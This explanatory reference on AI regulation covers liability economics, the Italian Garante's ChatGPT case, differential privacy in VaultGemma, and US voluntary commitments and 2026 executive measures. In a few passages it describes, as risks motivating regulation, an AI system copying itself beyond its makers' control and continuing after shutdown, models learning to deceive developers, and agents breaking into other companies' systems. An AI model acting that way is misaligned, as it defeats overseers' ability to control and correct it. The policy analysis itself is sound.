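# When self-regulation and existing law are enough for AI risks, and when a ban is warranted

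## What self-regulation, liability, licensing and bans each need in order to work

Companies and governments use private rules and public laws to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. These range from promises that a company makes and enforces itself to laws that ban an activity outright. Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Some of its harms look like the kind that courts and data-protection offices already handle. Others may be too large to repair, and some researchers, employees and legislators want the law to prohibit the development that leads to them.

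AI harms range from those that can be repaired to those that may not be. Suppose a shop's customer-service chatbot shows a customer's address and card number to a stranger. The customer spots the fraud on her statement, the bank cancels the card, the shop takes the chatbot down, and someone pays for the loss. These remedies would not work against an AI system that had copied itself to computers outside its makers' control and kept working toward its goal after they cut the power to their own. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper on how governments might oversee frontier AI models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed evading human control among the capabilities that would make a model dangerous. They granted that it was unclear whether models would develop that way, but thought it rash to dismiss the possibility.

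### The instruments, from mildest to most severe

Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or through an industry body. In frontier AI, it usually takes the form of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer ties specific model capabilities to specific safeguards.

A company may keep a rule of its own that costs it money if customers reward it for doing so. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, Steven Shavell (2005) works out when they will. If buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, they add the expected loss to the price and choose the firm with the lowest total, so firms take the right amount of care without any law. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and in the model it takes none. Buyers' choices also do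 little to protect people whom an uncontrolled AI system might harm but who never chose its supplier. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation alone to be insufficient for frontier models, but they valued it as groundwork because regulators often build on standards and expertise that industry has already developed.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under the negligence rule, which is far more common than strict liability, a firm pays only if its care fell below a standard the court sets. Strict liability makes a firm pay for whatever harm it causes, and courts keep it mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

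Standards with inspection work earlier. The law sets out what a developer must do, and a supervisory authority checks whether the developer does it. The authority can demand documents, visit sites, order audits, publish the names of offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. The lightest version is a duty to disclose. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that large developers might have to report on their training, their safety tests and any risky capabilities that seem to have emerged. All of this requires staff who understand the technology. An agency without such staff depends on the firms it oversees to understand the risks, and may end up serving those firms.

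Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. Drug companies, for example, need approval to sell a drug, which they can get only after testing it. Requiring approval at the development stage is rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues found American examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass security checks and submit to inspection. Nuclear power is at the strictest end, with a separate operating licence for each site and inspectors who are effectively always present.

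The same white paper would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. A licensing office also needs a test that separates the models it should approve from the ones it should refuse, but in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Without such a test, the office can only guess or refuse every model, and refusing every model amounts to a ban.

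A ban proper is a legal prohibition with no route to individual approval.

### What a ban forbids, and for how long

A ban on a use forbids something people do with a model but doesn't restrict the model itself. Identity fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster used AI. A ban on release forbids a developer to offer the model to outsiders, either as a service or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A ban on development forbids building the model.

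The choice of rule depends on when the danger arises. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use are poorly suited to the most worrying frontier risks. If a system comes to deceive people, or to pursue aims its makers did not intend, it will probably acquire the tendency during training, and its users, who may be the ones it deceives, will have little chance of noticing. A ban on release applies earlier, but a developer can still run a dangerous model in-house, and a thief can still steal it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in violation of the terms.

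A ban on development closes that gap, but it also gives up every harmless use of the model, and its drafters must define in advance exactly what nobody may build. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, set its threshold for safety duties at 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below that threshold while outperforming many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type improve when they compute for longer before answering, which training compute doesn't measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, for instance any developer that spends more than a billion dollars a year on advanced AI research. They don't propose this as a trigger for a ban, but anyone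 drafting one faces the same problem of definition.

Bans also differ in how they end. A permanent ban stays until a legislature repeals it. A moratorium ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. If it depends on conditions, someone must be able to tell when they have been met. A pause is a company's own temporary stop, which the company can lift itself.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability, which lets a firm act and makes it pay for the damage, with rules that bind before any harm occurs. He found that the choice between them depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

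Liability works better than regulation when firms know more than the regulator about the risks they create, because each firm can then decide how much care its own risk deserves. A regulator who cannot see each firm's circumstances must set one standard for all of them. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), showed that the best uniform standard suits the firm of average risk, so it is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Regulation can work better if the regulator knows something the firms do not and they underestimate the danger. Frontier AI fits neither case well. Developers know far more about their own models than officials do, but one of the main worries of Anderljung and colleagues is that a model can develop dangerous capabilities that its developer did not predict or even detect.

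A firm that does not expect to be sued has little reason to spend money on preventing harm. Victims of a carcinogen with no smell or colour may never learn that anyone harmed them. Others know they are ill but cannot prove which factory was responsible. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss exceeds 50%, so a firm whose probability is always 40% never pays. AI raises a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Even responsibility for the leaked card number could be hard to assign if the shop rented its chatbot from one company, which had built it on another company's model.

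Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, stresses that courts act only after harm occurs, whereas officials ordinarily check compliance whether or not it does. The saving may be large when the harm is rare. But lawsuits are expensive once they start, and the estimates in Shavell's 2005 survey put the cost of running the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulation is cheaper when pollution affects millions of people slightly, because one rule about chimneys can replace a million claims.

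Shavell concluded in 1984 that societies had, broadly, chosen sensibly between liability and regulation. They leave the typical accident mainly to the courts and directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. The leaked card number resembles the typical accident because the victim finds out, the harm is limited, and the shop can probably afford to pay for it.

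### A firm that cannot pay

For the uncontrolled system, ability to pay matters most, and it helps to see the mechanism. Let a firm spend *x* on care. More care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the total of the two costs, *x + p(x)h*, to be as small as possible. The firm does a different sum. If it owns assets *y*, and victims sue successfully with probability *q*, then the firm minimises

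*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

because it can never lose more than it has. When suit is certain and the firm is rich enough, the two sums are the same and the firm takes exactly the care that society would want. Otherwise it takes less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is worth 100 billion dollars and that, without further precautions, it has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does 10 trillion dollars of harm. The expected harm is 10 billion dollars a year. Even if the developer is certain to be sued, it can lose only the 100 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is 100 million dollars a year, or 1% of the expected harm.

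The fraction of worthwhile care that liability motivates depends on what care costs, so 1% is only a rough figure. Suppose one measure would halve the probability of disaster, at a cost of $1 billion a year. It would save society $5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would take no care. If instead the probability falls in inverse proportion to spending, the formula implies that the developer would spend a tenth of the right amount. A developer worth $1 trillion would bear 10% of the risk, which is better but still far from enough. *q* may also be low, and a disaster that disabled the courts would bring it close to zero.

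The negligence rule reduces this problem a little, since a firm that meets the court's standard owes nothing and may find compliance less expensive than risking liability. In the example, though, the developer would spend at most 100 million dollars a year to be safe from suit. Damages can also understate the harm. Shavell notes that courts tend to value a death by the earnings lost, so damages for the deaths of children and old people are low.

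*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI legal advice, finds the same problem outside catastrophes, among early-stage companies whose ordinary mistakes could cost more than the company owns. Compulsory insurance is one remedy for firms of that size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums make a firm pay for its expected losses in advance, spread over the years, and that the law has to require the insurance because a firm gains nothing by insuring against bills it would never pay. The paper cites evidence from environmental liability that such mandates can improve outcomes. Shavell adds that the insurer must be able to observe the firm's precautions and set premiums accordingly, otherwise the insurance makes the firm more careless. Insurers' own assets are also limited, which is an obstacle to covering a loss of 10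 trillion dollars.

Shavell also considers a tax equal to the expected harm. In his example, a factory with 100,000 dollars has a 1% risk of causing a million dollars of damage. It couldn't pay for the damage, but it could pay a tax of 10,000 dollars. The hypothetical developer could likewise pay 10 billion a year, at least for a while. But the tax office would need to know that the probability is 0.1%, and an event that has never happened has no accident record from which to estimate it.

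Rules set in advance therefore have to provide most of the protection here. In Shavell's 1983 model, it is usually best to combine regulation with liability and set the regulatory standard somewhat lower than if regulation were used alone, because the threat of suit leads riskier firms to exceed the standard. Liability adds nothing only when that threat is very weak, and a developer that bears 1% of its risk is close to that case.

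*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the law needs better ways to respond after harm occurs, because no list of risks drawn up beforehand will be complete. AI systems change with their data and surroundings, and some harms show up only in real use. This seems right for chatbots and leaked data, but responding afterwards is little help when a harm leaves nobody able to respond. In such cases, the same uncertainty can be a reason to stop earlier. Whether it is enough to justify a ban depends on how valuable the banned activity would have been.

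### Five questions for the cases

The five questions below are this reference's own synthesis of Shavell's factors and the proposals for frontier AI. Few cases are relevant to all five.

1. **Can people see the harm and trace it to its source?** Courts depend on this, and so do customers, who cannot punish a firm for something they never hear about.
2. **Can anyone undo the harm or pay for it?** If so, it may be tolerable to wait for the harm and then send a bill. If not, the control has to act beforehand.
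3. **Is there a safeguard whose working someone can measure?** Standards and licences need one. Without it an inspector can confirm that a firm followed its procedure, and has no way to tell whether the procedure does any good.
4. **Does a firm gain from care when its rivals take none?** Where care only costs money, a company's own rule is likely to last until it becomes expensive.
5. **Can an outsider check whether the firm is keeping the rule?** This is verification. A ban on development needs it badly, because anyone who builds in secret gains ground on everyone who has stopped.

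## Privacy: how existing law dealt with ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched four months earlier, had a leak much like the shop's. A bug in an open-source library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Strangers may also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. OpenAI suspended the service and fixed the bug. The leak may have exposed the data of 440 people in Italy, according to a later decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024).

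The Garante learned of the leak from the press. Its inquiry soon turned to the larger question of how OpenAI had obtained the personal data it used to train its models.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March the Garante's president signed an emergency order requiring OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. The order applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order, which do not include the leak that started the inquiry. OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data. It had no legal basis that the GDPR accepts, such as consent, for training on the data. ChatGPT's statements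 about people were sometimes false. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. Its managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and six days later Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. Seven were due by 30 April, and the Garante would lift the stop once OpenAI had met them. They required a public notice explaining the training, a way for people to object to it, and an age question at sign-up. OpenAI also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to let people have ChatGPT's errors about them corrected or, where that was technically impossible, have their data erased. The other two conditions, a plan for real age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

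OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements, and ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported that day that ChatGPT was available again. The company had published the notice and added forms for objecting and for requesting deletion. It now claimed a "legitimate interest" in training on personal data, a legal basis that doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object. New users had to enter a date of birth, but a child could enter a false one. On correcting false statements, OpenAI said only that its research was continuing and that people could write in.

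### What Article 58 allows

Article 58 of the GDPR gives this power to the Garante and every other national data protection authority in the EU. It lets an authority demand information from a company, warn it, order it to comply, or fine it. Under paragraph 2(f), an authority can also limit processing temporarily or permanently, including by banning it. The Garante used 2(f) to stop the processing in March and 2(d), the power to order compliance, to set the conditions in April.

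A data protection authority can act without showing that anyone has lost money and without a judge's permission, though the company can go to court afterwards. The Italian authority's president could act alone, provided its board ratified the order within 30 days, which it did on 8 April.

A ban under the GDPR is narrower than a ban on developing a technology because it binds one company, covers only personal data, and can end when the company complies. ChatGPT's suspension in Italy had an even narrower effect. Blocking Italian visitors did not remove Italians' data from models OpenAI had already trained, and users in other countries could still ask ChatGPT about Italians.

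### The fine and the Court of Rome

The inquiry continued after the service returned. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, about 1.58% of its worldwide turnover for 2023. The law allows fines of up to 4% for the most serious breaches, which would have been about 38 million euros.

Nine million euros of the fine was for launching ChatGPT without first establishing a legal basis for the training, without properly informing people and without checking ages. Another 320,000 euros was for failing to report the leak to the Garante, and the remaining 5.68 million was for disobeying the April order. That order required OpenAI to agree the content of its information campaign with the Garante, but OpenAI started the campaign, with a newspaper interview and advertisements in two dailies, without doing so. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new campaign for six months.

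OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that never expected to run a mass consumer service. Garante Privacy answered that a company must comply before it starts processing personal data, whether or not its product becomes popular.

The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full sum, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court based its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), entirely on which country's authority had the right to decide. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for processing that affects people in several. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act against it. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary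 as its EU establishment.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. It had sent Ireland only the continuing ones, including the complaint that ChatGPT makes false statements about people. The judge disagreed and followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. She held that any undecided case moves to the new lead authority, whatever the kind of breach. She did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so the judgment did not settle whether the company broke the law when it trained on Italians' data.

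Legal commentators have criticized this first-instance ruling. *Establish, Then Escape?* finds the reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around the launch of a product. A company could launch from outside the Union and, once an authority opened a case, set up an office in another member state before the decision. The court's reason for its rule was that a fixed cut-off makes it less likely that two authorities claim the same case, or that none does, but the rule also gives a company some choice of regulator after it has broken the law.

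In court, OpenAI challenged only the fine and the order to run a new campaign, not the emergency stop of 2023, which was a separate decision. According to the judgment, Article 66 still lets any national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases.

### A safeguard with a number attached

The case for calling privacy a solvable problem rests on engineering as well as on the Garante. An authority can order a company to protect personal data, and engineers have a safeguard, differential privacy, whose strength they can state in advance. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006.

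Language models need it because they learn some of their training text by heart. Someone who types the start of a passage may get the rest back, including a phone number or an address. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one record. A training procedure *M*, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every such pair, and for every set *S* of possible results,

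*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ*

The model would behave in any given way with a similar probability whether or not it was trained on your record. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is an allowance, which engineers keep tiny, for outcomes that exceed that limit. If both are zero, no record makes any difference and the model learns nothing.

Suppose a card number appears once in the training data, and a model trained without it would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it in response to a given prompt. With ε = 2, *e^ε* is about 7.4, so training on the number can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. An unprotected model might repeat the number every time. The same ε gives weaker protection if the secret is that someone's record was in the data at all, as it might be for a model trained on a cancer clinic's files. An attacker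 who starts out 50% sure that the record was included could end up 88% sure.

Google has trained a language model this way from scratch. Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma*. The model has a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At each training step, they computed how each piece of text would change the model, scaled down any change above a fixed size to that size, and added random noise to the combined result. The size limit prevents any one text from having a large influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. They processed about 518,000 pieces of text per step to keep the noise small relative to the combined change. The finished model has a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

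The protection made the model markedly worse. These are its scores beside those of Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

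Sinha and colleagues put the setback at roughly five years of progress. Some of the gap may instead come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe.

Newer measurements suggest that VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the same three models by FactScore, the share of a text's claims that a reference source supports. On science topics, Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%, VaultGemma 39.5% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, VaultGemma (43.2%) was closer to Gemma 3 (51.9%) and well ahead of GPT-2 (27.7%).

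This also matters legally, because the GDPR requires accuracy and false statements about people were one of the Garante's four grounds. These topics did not test whether the same loss appears when a model writes about people. If it does, a developer that protects people's data better may have a model that describes them less accurately.

### Where "solvable" stops

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether their model, VaultGemma, had memorised any training text. They took about a million samples of that text, gave models the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text, though the newer ones reproduced less than the older ones. The researchers detected no memorisation in VaultGemma.

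That is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it protects a given person, because the guarantee covers a single sequence of text and facts about one person can appear in many. In the worst case, the factor of *e^ε* for text in one sequence grows to *e^(kε)* for text in *k* sequences. VaultGemma's training data included some documents up to seven times. For *k* = 7 and ε = 2, the factor is about 1.2 million, so the formula would put no limit on the chance of producing the card number in the example above, though the model may well not repeat such text.

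Deleting personal data from a trained model is harder than preventing the model from memorising it. A company can delete a customer's row from a database, but a model's weights hold patterns from which it can sometimes regenerate a text, mixed with everything else it has learned. Retraining the model without a person's data would remove that data's influence, but a developer can't retrain a large model for every request. It can filter the model's answers, which hides the information from ordinary users but leaves the weights unchanged. Sinha and colleagues warn that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning leaves in place whatever the model memorised earlier, and can give a false sense of security. If the developer has published the weights, an order to delete also has to reach everyone who downloaded them.

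None of the nine conditions the Garante set in April 2023 limited memorisation or required OpenAI to test for it. They dealt with notices, forms, legal grounds, ages and publicity, which an official can check without examining the model. The Garante showed that it could order changes, and Google showed that a small model could have a measurable guarantee, but nobody in this case required a developer of a leading model to provide one.

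Enforcement has also been slow and uneven. The stop came ten days after the leak. The fine took another nineteen months, and the annulment came three years after the leak, without a ruling on OpenAI's conduct. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the record in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The Garante has continued to act against AI services, and in July 2026 it fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, 158,000 euros over failings that included its privacy notices and its protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report. The authority's account of its year's work, Garante Privacy (2026), also describes a warning to users of deepfake services, which imitate people's faces and voices.

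### Why existing law was enough here

Existing law still met the most urgent need in Italy, because users could see the leak and OpenAI could repair it. The leak was also small, so the long inquiry and the lawsuit that followed did little further harm to the 440 people affected.

OpenAI could obey the stop order simply by blocking visitors from Italy, and anyone there could easily check whether it had. It also had a reason to meet the conditions quickly, because ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy could not use it until it did.

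A regulator would find loss of control much harder to deal with. The regulator could still have the same kind of legal power to demand documents from a known company and order it to stop, but that power would have to come from another law, such as the EU AI Act, because Article 58 covers only personal data. A system that deceives its developers might also give no warning as obvious as users seeing the titles of strangers' chats. A stop order works only while the company can still switch the system off. Blocking users in one country would leave the system running everywhere else, and a model may be dangerous while still in training, before it has any users to block.

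An even more important difference is that differential privacy puts a proven limit on how much one record can affect a model, while nobody has a comparable limit on the chance that a highly capable system escapes control. A regulator therefore could not make such a limit a condition for letting the company resume. The regulator would also have to know before training began which country's authority was in charge. In the ChatGPT case, that question was still in court three years after the leak.

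## Promises to governments: the White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

The Garante could order OpenAI to change its service because a law already gave it that power. American presidents have mostly asked frontier AI companies for promises instead. Joe Biden's White House collected one set in 2023 and Donald Trump's collected another in 2026.

### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

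The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to have outside experts do the same. They would share information about risks with each other and governments. They would guard the weights of unreleased models against thieves and disloyal staff, and reward outsiders who found security flaws. They would develop ways to mark sound and images made by AI, and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two promises were to research harms to society, such as discrimination, and to use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

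The July text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version to models more powerful than the signatory's best one. Read literally, neither covered a model that a company was already selling.

### Scoring the companies

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The White House had not defined what would count as keeping each promise, so they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words from the original text. For example, they split the commitment on harms to society into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

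The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 pairs. For each pair, they searched what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the initial disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

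The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
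| Research on harms to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and received their points because they had nothing to mark. The other eight still averaged 83.9%, and Apple was the only one of them to score zero.

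Companies scored lowest on weight security, with an average of either 17% or 23%. Wang and colleagues list Palantir, a data-analysis company, among 11 companies with no points in their text, which gives 17%, but give it full marks in their score table, which gives 23%. Meta, whose LLaMA weights had leaked a few months before it signed, scored zero.

Individual indicators show more clearly which promises companies keep. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. They were also the only companies to red-team for every kind of risk on the White House's list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

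### What the scores measure

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. A company also has good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. But at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping a thief.

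A point also does not prove that a company did the work well. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories scored an average of 69.0%, and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what these companies would have done anyway.

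The study measures how much an outsider could confirm from the companies' own publications, which was about half. The companies' own claims were not a reliable substitute for that confirmation. Meta considered the promise to share information fulfilled because it had published material about its models, but the researchers gave points for that promise only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report bugs but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

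Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what would count as keeping them, apply to companies according to what they do, and include a way for the public to check whether companies keep them. They suggest, for example, that each company issue a report six months after it signs.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, but left the companies' commitments alone. His administration began building its own arrangement in 2026, after frontier models became good enough at breaking into computers to worry national security officials.

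Some of those officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs in the United States. But the draft executive order ruled out compulsory licensing and gave the government only up to 90 days with a new model. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then cancelled it after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

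Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in this way:

- Federal agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how capable a model is in cyber operations.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
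- A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

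So a developer does not break the order by declining to take part or by releasing a model that alarmed the reviewers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that deceived its developers but was not unusually good at hacking would not qualify.

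### How voluntary the review is

The agencies finished the framework in August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted it at a White House meeting, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reconstructed its contents from other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though her source says neither condition is clearly defined. Developers submit a model for review by officials from several agencies when it is nearly ready to launch. The framework apparently excludes models with published weights, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington.

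During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment where the company's own employees have limited access to it. This goes further than the order and would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals for regulation had ignored.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, because a company has several reasons to cooperate with a review it could legally refuse. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's advice to clients, mentions credibility with national security agencies and a say in who gets early access. A developer also may not feel free to ignore an official's objection, because the government has already acted against a model it considered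 dangerous. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

If the review does work like a licence, it is less transparent than one. An applicant for a drug licence knows what it must prove, and the public knows that it had to prove it. In this review the tests are secret, and smaller developers don't know where the threshold lies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Bills now before Congress would give a regulator explicit power to stop a model, which might be a smaller change from the current arrangement than it sounds.

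### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump met technology executives and signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. "Super Intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not AI that exceeds human ability, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

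The accord has four layers. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the fixes.

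These layers would fill some of the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. The accord makes someone responsible for each check and gives an outsider a regular role. The public gains much less. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, no supervising agency and no requirement to publish the audits, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. It also sets no standards for the auditors' qualifications, methods or independence, so each company can choose and pay its own.

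The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. This could help keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another law firm's briefing, warns that it may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

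On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold's (2026) Semafor report *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days from that date, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

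*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the force divides its work. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department, is building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches and hacks. The force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

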